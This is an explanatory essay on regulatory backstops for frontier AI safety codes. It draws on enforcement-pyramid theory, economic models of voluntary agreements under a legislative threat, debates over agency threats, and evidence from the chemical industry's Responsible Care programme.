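# Regulatory backstops for frontier AI safety codes: when a threat to impose standards works

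## Self-regulation, co-regulation and the enforcement pyramid

A regulatory backstop is a power to impose binding rules on an industry if its own rules are missing, too weak or ignored. Governments have long kept such powers in reserve. In British financial services in the 1980s, for example, associations of brokers and dealers wrote and enforced most of the rules, but the state could rewrite them. Since 2023 several governments have tried or promised something similar for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

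A frontier AI safety code is a set of written rules for frontier AI developers. It usually covers how a developer tests its models for severe risks (such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons), what safeguards must be in place before a release, and what the developer tells the authorities. Some codes consist of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep. Others are backed by statute. Many developers also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. A code may do little more than require developers to have a framework and follow it.

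The usual reason for letting AI companies write their own safety rules is that they know their models better than any ministry does. But they could also lose money under strict rules. The theory of how a government might use companies' knowledge while keeping their self-interest in check grew largely out of 1980s studies of coal mines, nursing homes and drug companies. Its best-known statement is *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992).

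### Who writes the rules, and who enforces them

Under self-regulation, companies or their trade association write the rules and police them. Some large drug companies did this vigorously. At one Australian subsidiary of an American firm, three head-office inspectors arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. But as Ayres and Braithwaite point out, a company may be better able than the government to police its own conduct without being more willing to do so. Left alone, it will tend to skip measures that cost it money in the long run.

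Under command regulation, the other extreme, the state writes the rule and punishes whoever breaks it. For example, a law might require every plant of a certain kind to install a scrubber, a device that removes sulfur from smoke.

In co-regulation, which falls between self-regulation and government regulation, industry drafts the rules and a public body approves, enforces or replaces them. Australian retailers, the competition regulator and consumer groups negotiated such a code for supermarket scanners. Under the code, a shopper who found that the till had charged the wrong price got the item free.

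Ayres and Braithwaite's own proposal, enforced self-regulation, applies to individual companies, though other writers also use the term for whole industries. Each firm writes a rulebook that fits its business, and a regulator ratifies it or sends it back as too lax. The firm sets up an internal inspection group, and a breach of the firm's own rules becomes an offence. If management overrules the head of that group, the head must report it to the regulator or face criminal liability. Ayres and Braithwaite use company accounts as an example. A law that demands "true and fair" accounts is so vague that a defendant can always find an eminent accountant to approve of what it did, while one detailed standard for banks, manufacturers and backyard businesses would fit hardly any of them. A firm that has written its own precise accounting rules, and had them ratified, can't use that defence. A law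 that requires a frontier AI developer to write a safety framework and then punishes departures from it works on much the same principle, but the ratification step is easy to leave out, and without it a company can avoid punishment by promising little.

Finally, meta-regulation means regulating how a company manages its own risks, instead of prescribing what it must do. Since the 1990s, for example, American meat and poultry plants have each had to write and follow their own plan for finding and controlling hazards.

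### Two pyramids

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange a regulator's options in a pyramid. The enforcement pyramid for a single company has persuasion at its wide base. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, followed by civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The width of each layer represents the share of enforcement activity that takes place there. A bank regulator would choose different measures from a mines inspectorate, but the particular choice matters little as long as there are several measures, they get steadily harsher, and the company knows about them.

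A parallel pyramid, the one most relevant to backstops, applies to an entire industry, and its layers are ways of regulating. Government starts by offering self-regulation. If the industry abuses the offer, government moves up to enforced self-regulation, then to command regulation with discretionary punishment, and finally to command regulation with automatic punishment. Braithwaite (1990), in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, stresses that the upper layers are meant to keep business in the bottom one. An industry has less reason to make self-regulation work if government rules out tougher regulation.

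A firm may gain by cutting corners while its rivals behave, but all of them lose if this provokes a political backlash and harsher regulation. Trade associations therefore have reason to discipline their members, and often to exaggerate to them how close that regulation is. A regulatory threat is a signal from a legislator or regulator that binding rules will follow unless companies change their conduct. It works through companies' fear of harsher regulation, and economists have since modelled when it should succeed.

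Regulators can also design the backstop as a default rule that applies to any firm that does not propose acceptable rules of its own. Often the sensible default is one that suits most firms. Ayres and Braithwaite also see a use for defaults that suit hardly any, because an unpalatable default puts the burden on the powerful party to propose and justify something better. A vague power to "consider legislation" does not create this burden.

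The enforcement pyramid also discourages stalling. A rational company may delay even when compliance would cost it less than the eventual penalty, because delay postpones the expense and bargaining may yield concessions. This incentive lasts only while the penalty stays fixed, so a regulator can remove it by making inspections more frequent and sanctions heavier with each month of delay.

### Tit-for-tat

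Ayres and Braithwaite propose that a regulator move up and down the ladder by playing tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory. They drew on the political scientist John Scholz, who treated enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both cheat than if both cooperate. His example was a plant that emitted sulfur. Each cell below shows the tons of pollution removed in a year and the firm's cost in dollars.

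| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The firm saves $1 million by evading, whichever column the agency chooses. The agency also does better by enforcing the letter of the law, gaining 25 tons whichever row the firm chooses. It might, for instance, demand the scrubber after the firm has found a cleverer way to cut sulfur. So the firm evades, the agency enforces the letter of the law, and they end up in the bottom right-hand cell, with dirtier air and higher costs than in the top left.

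Repetition changes the outcome. A tit-for-tat regulator proceeds like this:

1. It opens with advice and flexibility, and threatens nobody.
2. It carries on in that way for as long as the firm complies.
3. When the firm cheats, it switches to punishment at once.
4. When the firm returns to compliance, it forgives and goes back to flexibility.

Against such a regulator, a firm that always evades saves $1 million in the first year and pays an extra $1 million every year after that. Complying costs less overall if the firm values next year's money at more than half of this year's, after allowing for the chance that it won't face the regulator again. The threshold is the same for a firm that cheats once and then complies, because it saves $1 million but pays $4 million instead of $2 million the next year, when it is punished. A firm that never expects to meet the regulator again will cheat, which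 is why Ayres and Braithwaite concede that opening with persuasion fails against a determined profit-seeker in a one-off encounter.

Braithwaite had reached the same prescription from the opposite premise. He found in interviews and site visits that managers often took costly steps because the law required them or because they thought them right, even where no inspector had ever prosecuted anyone. He concluded that most executives have both a law-abiding self and a profit-maximising self, and that the way a regulator treats them helps determine which one prevails. People who see themselves as responsible resent an inspector who treats them as crooks, and they resist. His main reason for trusting the prescription is that two such different accounts of motive both lead to it.

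There are also practical reasons to try persuasion first. Punishment is expensive, and a mines inspectorate that prosecutes every breach will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Firms under constant threat look for loopholes, the state closes them with ever more specific rules, and inspectors end up checking for small, visible breaches while the underlying problems remain. Friendly inspectors also learn more. In nursing homes and coal mines, staff commonly took the inspector aside to point out problems that head office had refused to fix. Where technology changes quickly, as it does in frontier AI perhaps more than in any other industry, detailed regulations are out of date before anyone can enforce them, so the regulator has to appeal to the purpose of the law.

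None of this works without punishment held in reserve. Chester Bowles, drawing on his time at the US Office of Price Administration in the Second World War, estimated that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the remaining 75 percent would probably comply, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. These figures are one official's impression and shouldn't be treated as measurements, but they do show that the threat is mainly meant for the large middle group, who will not keep bearing costs that cheats escape.

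### The benign big gun

In the mid-1980s Peter Grabosky and John Braithwaite studied 96 Australian regulatory agencies and sorted them statistically by how they enforced the law. The agencies in one cluster held enormous powers but never, or hardly ever, used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks and seize gold. The Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could close a station by revoking its licence, and oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig at huge cost. These agencies rarely brought even ordinary prosecutions. An observer described the Tribunal's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows". Braithwaite named such agencies "benign big guns".

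From this he conjectured that the more severe the sanctions at the top of the pyramid, the more cases a regulator can settle at the bottom. He predicted that cooperation and compliance would be greatest where a regulator plays tit-for-tat and has a graded range of sanctions with a severe one at the top. But Braithwaite acknowledged that the data could not show which of the 96 agencies were better at achieving their goals. The study found that agencies with more severe sanctions tended to rely on persuasion, which could also be because they were too timid, or too close to their industries, to act. Later researchers have tried to test parts of the theory statistically, but the original study is weaker evidence for it than people sometimes assume.

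Braithwaite argues in both accounts that a government needs more than one drastic power. No regulator can take a television station off the air for an ordinary offence, because neither politicians nor the public would accept it. The station's owners know this, so the threat does not make them cooperate. Juries similarly acquit when they think a mandatory sentence is excessive. Ayres and Braithwaite compare a regulator with only a drastic sanction to a country with nuclear weapons and no army, which must either overreact to a border incident or do nothing. The remedy is to add intermediate sanctions, so that each level of misconduct meets a response the public will accept. Scott (2017), in *The regulatory state and beyond*, uses the term "broken pyramid" for a regime with a wide gap between the warning and the next available step, and thinks it may be worse than having no formal sanctions.

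Banning a popular AI model or passing a new statute might be justified in an extreme case, but threatening to do either is not a believable response to a late safety report.

A regulator with modest powers can achieve more than expected if it manages appearances well. In the 1980s, British water pollution inspectors could obtain only tiny fines. They emphasised the shame of appearing in court, kept quiet about the size of the fines, and made each step towards prosecution look unavoidable. Scott reports that the British prisons inspectorate and the National Audit Office, which had no formal sanctions against the bodies they oversaw, used publicity as their most severe measure. But a single litigious company can expose a regulator's weakness, and so can the regulator itself. In 1987 the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal complained publicly that gaps in the legislation had made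 the tribunal a toothless tiger, and newspapers used the phrase in headlines.

### Regulating the company's own management

Other names for meta-regulation include "management-based regulation" and "regulation of self-regulation". In *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation*, Coglianese and Mendelson (2010) treat both meta-regulation and self-regulation as alternatives to command regulation whose merits vary with the conditions. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) explain those conditions most clearly in *Management-Based Regulation*. They observe that a regulator can intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or when the results come out. Rules about action require the regulator to know which technique works, and rules about results require it to measure the results. When firms differ too much for one technique to suit them all and the harm is hard to observe, the regulator can still require every firm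 to plan properly.

Food safety is an example of this. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not detect microbes. In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture issued rules that require each plant to write a plan identifying the hazards at every stage of processing and the points where it can control them. The plant must set a limit for each point, monitor it, decide in advance what to do when a reading exceeds the limit, and keep records. The plant chooses the limits and the methods. Government inspectors do not approve the plan beforehand, but they can review it and the records, take their own samples, and find the plant in violation if the plan is inadequate or the meat is bad.

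Management-based regulation is appealing for AI because developers know most about what their models can do, models differ, and no regulator wants to wait for the worst outcomes to happen in order to measure them. But a meat inspector can check results by putting a sample under a microscope. A regulator with no independent measure of results may end up judging documents instead, and Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that what counts as good management is ambiguous.

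Electricity and gas retailing in the Australian state of Victoria shows how the decay into paperwork can happen. F.C. Simon's book *Meta-regulation in Practice* follows energy regulation there and elsewhere in eastern Australia from roughly 2000 to 2015, when private suppliers replaced state monopolies, according to a 2018 *Book Review* in LSE Review of Books. Another review of *Meta-regulation in Practice* says the regulator analysed data that the companies had reported about themselves and found few systemic or material breaches. Meanwhile, salespeople were misleading customers on their doorsteps. Simon takes the case as evidence against meta-regulation as a theory. Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, replies that the regulators she describes were passive, defensive and weak, so the case shows what happens when regulators abdicate. "Abdication" is a fair description,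 but a theory that works only with vigorous regulators is less useful than it looks if the arrangement tends to make them passive, and self-reported compliance data gives a regulator an easy excuse not to investigate for itself.

In a 2007 chapter, summarised in Professional Standards Councils' *Meta-regulation*, the legal scholar Christine Parker argues that law can hold companies to account for their own responsibility programmes, but only if it recognises real procedural and substantive rights for the customers, employees and local communities whom companies can harm. She thinks most corporate responsibility schemes have little to do with that. In *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (2021), she again argues that several parties besides the state and the firm help to decide what compliance means.

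### Objections to the pyramid

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, give the fullest list of objections, drawing partly on fifty interviews at the British environment and food ministry. A regulator can escalate only after it notices a breach. In sea fishing, boats roam, landing places are many and skippers report their own catches, so nobody knew how many infringements went undetected. The pyramid is of little use to a regulator in that position. It also assumes that companies respond chiefly to the regulator, when competitive pressure may influence them far more, and that one regulator sends one clear message, when several may have overlapping duties. All three conditions are doubtful for frontier AI.

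The most important objection here is that a regulator cannot start with persuasion and escalate gradually if the first serious breach could be a disaster. Defenders of persuasion answer that companies comply more readily when they feel fairly treated, so persuasion should come first wherever possible. That argument is good for late reports and sloppy documentation but weak for the release of a dangerous model, so a regulator could reasonably escalate gradually in the former cases and go straight to severe sanctions in the latter.

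Baldwin and Black would keep the pyramid but want regulators to respond to more than whether a firm cooperates. Regulators should also consider the firm's culture and attitudes, the political and institutional setting, how different tools can clash, evidence on whether the regime is working, and changes in any of these. Baldwin and Black themselves worry that this may be more analysis than a regulator with limited time and staff can carry out. Braithwaite later moved some way toward their position. He kept negotiation as the starting point but let the next step depend on the kind of firm, with deterrence for calculating firms and removal from the market for incompetent or irrational ones. Ayres and Braithwaite had said from the start that no single strategy is best everywhere.

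Under tit-for-tat, a company that causes great harm and then cooperates may be punished less severely than one that commits a trivial breach and argues about it. The legal scholar Karen Yeung objects that this sacrifices proportionality and consistency for effectiveness. Scott answers that regulators can publish their enforcement policies and practices. That would make the treatment predictable, but would not by itself make the penalty fit the harm.

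Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that officials liked the pyramid because it gave their professional discretion a theoretical justification, and that scholars liked it as a practical tool that kept the regulation of capitalism out of politics. The normative questions about regulating capitalist economies, which had been central to Ayres and Braithwaite, were neglected. Lobel (2025), in *The AI Regulatory Pyramid*, uses the pyramid to classify tools for regulating AI, from soft and collaborative to hard and adversarial. She treats the range as dynamic and dependent on context, and adds matters that no ladder of sanctions contains, such as skill-building, market competition and infrastructure. The taxonomy is useful, but it leaves open what would make a company believe that government will move from the soft tools to the hard ones.

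A regulator that is free to move up and down the pyramid can also abuse that freedom. Ayres and Braithwaite warned bluntly about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In the study of 96 agencies, a cooperative style was more common where an agency dealt with few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms, and recruited from the industry. These conditions favor capture and even bribery as much as they favor trust. Rotating the inspectors makes corruption harder but destroys the long relationships that tit-for-tat depends on. A regulator of frontier AI would oversee a handful of companies and would have to hire many of its experts from them, so it would have both a strong basis for trust and a high risk of capture.

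Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy, tripartism, brings in a third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group. It gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and has the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. Other groups must be able to compete for its place, in case it too grows too close to the company. In workplace safety, the easiest case, an elected union representative accompanies the inspector, reads the report, and can bring an enforcement action if the inspector will not. Critics have replied that such groups may become unelected shadow regulators, that disputes over who represents the public could halt the process, and that little trust would survive in a country as litigious as the United States. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism as an experiment, and hoped for credible watchdogs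 more than for equal partners. They also warned that it fails where the third party has no power base and no information of its own, and both are hard to secure in frontier AI. A union representative already works in the factory, but an outside group that wants to check a developer's safety claims needs access to the model and people who know how to test it.

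## When a threat to regulate changes what companies do

Since the early 1990s, governments have signed hundreds of voluntary agreements with polluting industries. In many of them, companies promise to cut emissions and the government holds off on a law or a tax. Hardly any of these promises are legally binding, so economists have modeled why a company would make one and when it would keep it. Their models contain little that is specific to pollution, and they apply to safety testing with few changes.

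### What a threat is worth

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, provided the basic model. If a company refuses to act voluntarily, there is some probability *p* that the government will impose a standard that costs the company *C*. Refusal therefore costs it *p* × *C* on average, and it will accept voluntary measures costing *V* as long as

*V* ≤ *p* × *C*

Suppose a frontier AI developer expects an imposed testing standard to cost it $400 million a year, and puts the chance of adoption at 25 percent. It should be willing to spend up to $100 million a year on voluntary measures, on top of what it would spend anyway for commercial reasons, such as reassuring its customers. So a developer could spend far more than $100 million on safety even if the threat had no effect.

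The government may get more out of this than a quarter of the standard. The first safety measures are usually the cheapest, and each further step costs more. If cost rises with the square of how demanding the measures are, which economists often assume for convenience, $100 million pays for measures half as demanding as the $400 million standard. The government then gets half of the standard for certain instead of a one-in-four chance of all of it, and doesn't have to legislate. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), an earlier version of Segerson and Miceli's work, shows that with a single company, some agreement always leaves both sides better off. A higher probability of legislation generally makes the agreement stricter. If the probability is high enough, the agreement can reach the level that is best for society, though this isn't guaranteed.

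The table shows how the developer's $100 million ceiling changes with the circumstances. All figures are illustrative and assume that the developer discounts future costs at 10 percent a year.

| Situation after a refusal | Most the developer would spend voluntarily per year |
|---|---|
| 25% chance of the standard, which applies at once | $100 million |
| 10% chance | $40 million |
| 50% chance | $200 million |
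| 25% chance, but the standard applies only after three years | $75 million |
| 25% chance, applies after three years and is obsolete two years later | $34 million |
| Lobbying at $20 million a year cuts the chance from 25% to 10% | $60 million |

Delay matters because a developer pays for voluntary measures from the first year but pays to comply with a law only once it takes effect. If the technology then makes the law obsolete, the developer compares five years of voluntary spending with a one-in-four chance of two years of compulsory spending. Because AI models change every few months, delay may weaken a threat more than doubts about whether a law will pass.

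Lobbying lowers the ceiling on what a developer will accept, but by less than the fall in probability suggests. With a 10 percent chance of the standard, refusal costs the developer $40 million on average, plus $20 million for lobbying. An agreement would spare it both costs. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, argues that because an agreement saves the cost of lobbying, a company will accept one stricter than the watered-down law its lobbying would have produced. If companies always kept their word, such an agreement would always be better for the public than that law, although it would still fall short of the ideal.

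### Would the government go through with it?

A company has little reason to change its behavior if it thinks the government is bluffing. *Legislative Threats* (Halfteck, 2006) examines ten cases in which legislators threatened companies, professions, universities and other bodies with laws they would dislike. For such a threat to change behavior, the target has to believe that the legislator means it, which Halfteck calls the credibility condition, and think the law is likely enough to pass, which is the effectiveness condition. A threat can meet the first condition but not the second if the legislator is sincere but lacks the votes.

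Whether a threat is sincere depends partly on what the government would gain by carrying it out after a company refuses. Suppose the testing standard would bring the public a net benefit of $300 million, and an attempt to pass it has a 25 percent chance of success. The expected benefit of trying is $75 million. If the attempt costs the equivalent of $50 million in staff time, political favors and other bills set aside, the attempt is worthwhile. If it costs $100 million, a rational government will back down when the company refuses, so a company that can work this out will refuse.

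Halfteck mentions three ways around this problem: commitments that legislators make in advance, a reputation for following through, and emotion, since an angry legislator may press on with a bill even when it isn't worth the effort. Álvarez Ugarte (2026) argues in *Ruling by bullying* that hearings, formal requests for information and draft bills show more commitment than words alone, and so probably have more effect. A threat can also be credible without being certain. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* describes situations in which a government's best policy is to regulate with a probability of less than 100%, and it has no reason to abandon that policy later.

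*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) shows that a higher chance of legislation can lead companies to do less, even though the standard advice is to make the threat as strong as possible. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best under the strongest threat. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a bill comes forward only if an advocacy group pays for a campaign, and the industry can prevent the campaign by doing enough beforehand that the group no longer finds it worthwhile.

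Suppose the campaign would cost the group a tenth of what the law is worth to it. If a bill would have a 15 percent chance of passing, the industry makes a third of the cuts that the law would require, and the group doesn't campaign. If the chance is 50 percent, the industry would have to make 80 percent of the cuts to satisfy the group, so it makes none and waits to see whether the bill passes. At 90 percent, it makes almost nine-tenths of the cuts, because otherwise it will almost certainly have to make all of them. The moderate threat therefore works worst of the three, because the industry has to act on its own and gets nothing for cuts too small to satisfy the group. A government has a better chance of avoiding this problem if it can negotiate and can promise not to legislate in return for a moderate commitment.

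Lyon and Maxwell also offer an explanation for why companies act when legislation looks unlikely. An industry that does not know how costly a campaign would be for its opponents may do more than it otherwise would, to guard against determined opponents. They were thinking of American companies that cut greenhouse gas emissions in the early 2000s, while the Bush administration was rejecting mandatory limits.

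### How companies weaken the threat

Companies can try to change the probability of legislation as well as estimate it. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003) treats that probability as the outcome of a lobbying contest between polluters and environmental groups. In a common version of such a contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If a regulator puts the equivalent of $30 million into getting a law passed and the industry spends $90 million opposing it, the law has a 25 percent chance of passing. To raise that to 50 percent, the regulator would have to match the industry's spending.

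A company can also sign an agreement and then ignore it. In Glachant's 2004 model, the only punishment for a broken promise is that the government goes back to the legislature, which takes time. Suppose our developer expects three years to pass before the consequences arrive. Breaking the agreement then costs it $75 million a year in today's terms, so it will keep a promise that costs less than this and break one that costs more. But it would still sign a promise to spend $300 million, because signing and doing nothing costs it $75 million, whereas refusing to sign costs it $100 million. In this model a company is willing to sign anything, so the government can't tell from a signature whether the company will comply.

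The regulator in the model does not know how much the company cares about future costs, so it may have to ask for less than it would like to make compliance more likely. A legislature that is open to lobbying will pass weak laws, which makes an agreement more attractive by comparison but also weakens the punishment for breaking it. Glachant finds that agreements have the greatest advantage over legislation when the legislature is moderately open to lobbying.

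The least obvious way to weaken a threat is to behave well early. Anticipatory self-regulation means self-imposed measures that a company takes to make binding rules less likely. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, model it in three stages:

1. The company decides what to do on its own.
2. The regulator and the company try to negotiate an agreement.
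3. If they fail, the regulator decides how much effort to put into getting a law passed, and more effort means a higher chance of success.

The regulator's effort depends on how much the law would improve on what the company is already doing. Suppose our developer first adopts measures that cost $16 million a year. With the same cost curve as before, these are a fifth as demanding as the threatened standard, but they might provide about a third of its benefit because the first measures tend to do the most good. The regulator now has less to gain from a law, so it tries less hard, and the chance of adoption falls from 25 percent to perhaps 16 percent. If negotiations fail, the developer has a 16 percent chance of paying $400 million and an 84 percent chance of paying only the $16 million, for an expected cost of about $77 million. Spending $16 million early therefore lowers the most it would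 agree to spend in total from $100 million to $77 million.

Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that when a company regulates itself before negotiating with the regulator, the public is worse off than if the company had waited. The company does this only if it expects the regulator to bargain hard, because it would get most of what it wants from a weak negotiator anyway.

If the government legislates without negotiating first, early self-regulation benefits the public because it remains in place if the bill fails. Fleckinger and Glachant find that a regulator with little bargaining power would do better if it could not make voluntary agreements. Their results depend on the regulator being able to influence whether a law passes. If it can influence only how strict the law is, early self-regulation neither helps nor harms the public.

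The model may still overestimate the benefits of early self-regulation, because it assumes that a company cannot reverse the measures it adopts. An AI developer can rewrite its safety framework at any time. It could publish a strong framework while a bill is under discussion and weaken it once the bill fails, leaving the public with neither the law nor the safety measures. A legislature that holds off because of voluntary commitments should at least make sure it can act quickly if companies withdraw them.

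### When several companies are involved

A government usually threatens a whole industry, whose members have different interests. In *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements*, Manzini and Mariotti (2003) analyze negotiations between a regulator and several firms and find that the firm with the most aggressive attitude to environmental control essentially determines the outcome. They call this the "toughest firm principle". It makes sense if the regulator needs every firm's consent, because the firm most willing to walk away can insist on its own terms. In a negotiation over a frontier AI safety code, the developer with the strongest objections could determine how strict the code is for everyone, including developers that would have accepted a much stricter one.

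A government can avoid this by going ahead without the toughest firm, but other firms may then free ride. If some companies do enough to prevent a law, the rest avoid it too without doing anything. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this with two identical firms, each of which emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and threatens a tax of $4 a unit if the firms miss the target.

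If both firms cut their emissions to 8 units, each earns $96. If one does nothing, it still earns $100, while the other has to cut to 6 units to meet the target and earns $84. If neither acts, the tax leaves each with $64. Either firm would rather do all the work than pay the tax, but would much rather the other did it. In the stable outcome, one firm makes the entire reduction, which meets the target but costs more in total than if the two had shared the work.

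With a stricter target of 12 units, a firm that acts alone earns $36, the same as it would keep under the corresponding tax. This creates another stable outcome, in which no firm acts and the tax takes effect.

Dawson and Segerson find that an industry can reach its target even if some firms free ride. This is less reassuring for AI, because one firm's pollution cuts can offset another's emissions, but one developer's thorough testing cannot offset a rival's release of a dangerous model. If safety depends on the least careful company, partial participation is a failure even when most of the industry has signed.

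Segerson and Miceli warned that free riding could prevent an agreement. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* finds that if outsiders benefit as much as signatories, no agreement will form unless the regulator sets a target for the industry. If signatories benefit more, an agreement can hold only with a minimum participation rule, under which it takes effect only if enough firms join. Another remedy is to aim the threat at individual companies. Any developer that stays out of a code or ignores it then faces binding rules regardless of what its rivals do, so it gains nothing from their compliance.

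### Is it legitimate to govern by threat?

A successful threat changes what companies do without a new law. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, thinks this can be a good thing in industries that are changing quickly, where the facts are unclear. The threats he means are warning letters, official speeches and private meetings in which an American agency indicates that it may act against some conduct. If the agency makes a rule for such an industry, the rule is likely to bring a long period of uncertainty while the courts review it, and then to fix a poor guess in law for years. If the agency does nothing, the industry's habits and business models will settle without any public influence. A threat lets the agency influence them in the meantime. Wu thinks informal methods are much harder to justify in mature industries.

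One of his examples is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator. Powell told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including users' freedom to use the applications of their choice. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. In less than a month, the company promised to stop and paid $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing.

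Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, regards the same episode as an abuse. Powell had made up the rules in a speech, and in 2010 an appeals court threw out a similar FCC order against the cable company Comcast because the agency had no authority to issue it. Brito also thinks Wu offers a false choice. An agency that lacks facts can hold an inquiry, run workshops, or start to write a rule and stop if it turns out to be unnecessary. Regulators who know too little about an industry to write good rules for it also know too little to make good threats. Finally, Brito thinks Wu contradicts himself by calling threats harmless because companies may ignore them and useful because companies don't.

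Brito's case study is Buckyballs, a desk toy made of small, powerful magnets. Its maker went out of business after what Brito describes as threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, even though the company had removed a noncompliant age label and added warnings. The case shows how much informal pressure can harm a small company. But children had been swallowing the magnets and suffering intestinal blockages, and Brito gives too little weight to the further injuries that might have occurred during a slower procedure.

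Álvarez Ugarte takes a position between the two. He defines regulatory threats more broadly than Wu, so that even a report or a set of guidelines can count, and considers them a normal early stage of democratic lawmaking. His main worry is secrecy. To measure it, he classified 92 events from 2021 that a court had described in *Missouri v. Biden*, a lawsuit over federal pressure on social media companies. Of these, 67 were emails, calls or meetings, and only 23 were public announcements. The lawsuit was about private pressure, so these figures may exaggerate its share, and critics dispute the court's account of the events. Still, American courts try to separate lawful persuasion from unlawful coercion, and they can hardly do so if nobody outside knows what officials said. Álvarez Ugarte would require officials to keep records of their contacts with companies and disclose them regularly.

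Halfteck is even more critical, though he accepts that threats control behavior well when society is complex and changes quickly. A legislator who gets results by threat avoids a vote by colleagues, a possible presidential veto and review by the courts. Halfteck concludes that in the long run the harm from bypassing these checks always outweighs the benefits. He would replace threats with legislation that focuses on outcomes or risks, takes effect only after a delay, and expires under certain conditions.

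Brito's objection is convincing against officials who threaten things they have no power to do, but much less so against a backstop that a legislature has already enacted, with published criteria for its use and a right of appeal. Companies then know in advance what will trigger binding rules, and the agency keeps much of the flexibility that Wu values, because it doesn't have to write the detailed rules until it needs them. But the legislature has to create the power before anything has gone wrong, when it has the least reason to act.

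### Six questions to ask of any backstop

These models and disputes suggest six questions to ask about any government that lets frontier AI developers write their own rules.

1. Does the legal power already exist? If it does, companies only have to guess whether the regulator will use it. A promised law also has to survive elections, lobbying and competition from other bills, all of which make it less likely and push it further into the future.

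2. Are there intermediate sanctions? Without them, as the enforcement pyramid implies, companies can discount a threatened ban for all but the worst breaches.

3. Can rules arrive before they are outdated? In the worked example, a three-year wait followed by two years of useful life cut the value of the threat by about two-thirds. A regulator with draft standards ready, or with the power to update them quickly, loses less.

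4. Can the regulator see breaches? In Glachant's model, a broken promise always leads to punishment. If the regulator notices only half of them, companies will spend only half as much to keep their word.

5. Will politicians back it? Even a regulator with full legal powers needs ministers or legislators who will defend it when a company complains about lost jobs or investment. Companies will watch how politicians talk about the regulator, and will adjust their estimate of the probability.

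6. Can firms afford to leave the market? A standard can't cost a company more than it would lose by leaving. If our developer earns only $60 million a year in a country, it would leave rather than pay $400 million, and a 25 percent chance of the standard is worth only $15 million in voluntary measures. Its threat to withdraw may also frighten the government out of acting. A large market is much harder to abandon, so the same law can be a serious threat in one country and an empty one in another.

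## Measured effects of regulatory threats in other industries

Most of the statistical evidence on self-regulation under threat comes from American factories, because their pollution data are public. Since 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly reports from individual plants on how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. Researchers can use this database, the Toxics Release Inventory, to compare companies that joined a voluntary program with companies that did not.

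### A code without sanctions

The American chemical industry launched its own program, Responsible Care, in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Under the codes, companies had to reduce waste, for instance, but not by any specific amount. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none for that reason in the program's first decade, and one of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

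In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

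Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and did not improve faster. Between 1990 and 1996 they seem to have improved more slowly. In the company-level estimates, the yearly rate of emissions reduction increased after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. In the plant-level estimates, which are more favorable to the program, reductions at members' plants also sped up, but only about half as much as at other plants.

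It is safer to conclude that Responsible Care members improved no faster than non-members than that they improved more slowly. In the main comparison, the difference is no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allow for lasting differences between firms, a test that depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. Nobody knows what the industry would have done without the program. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, and Responsible Care may have prompted more improvement among non-members than members by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

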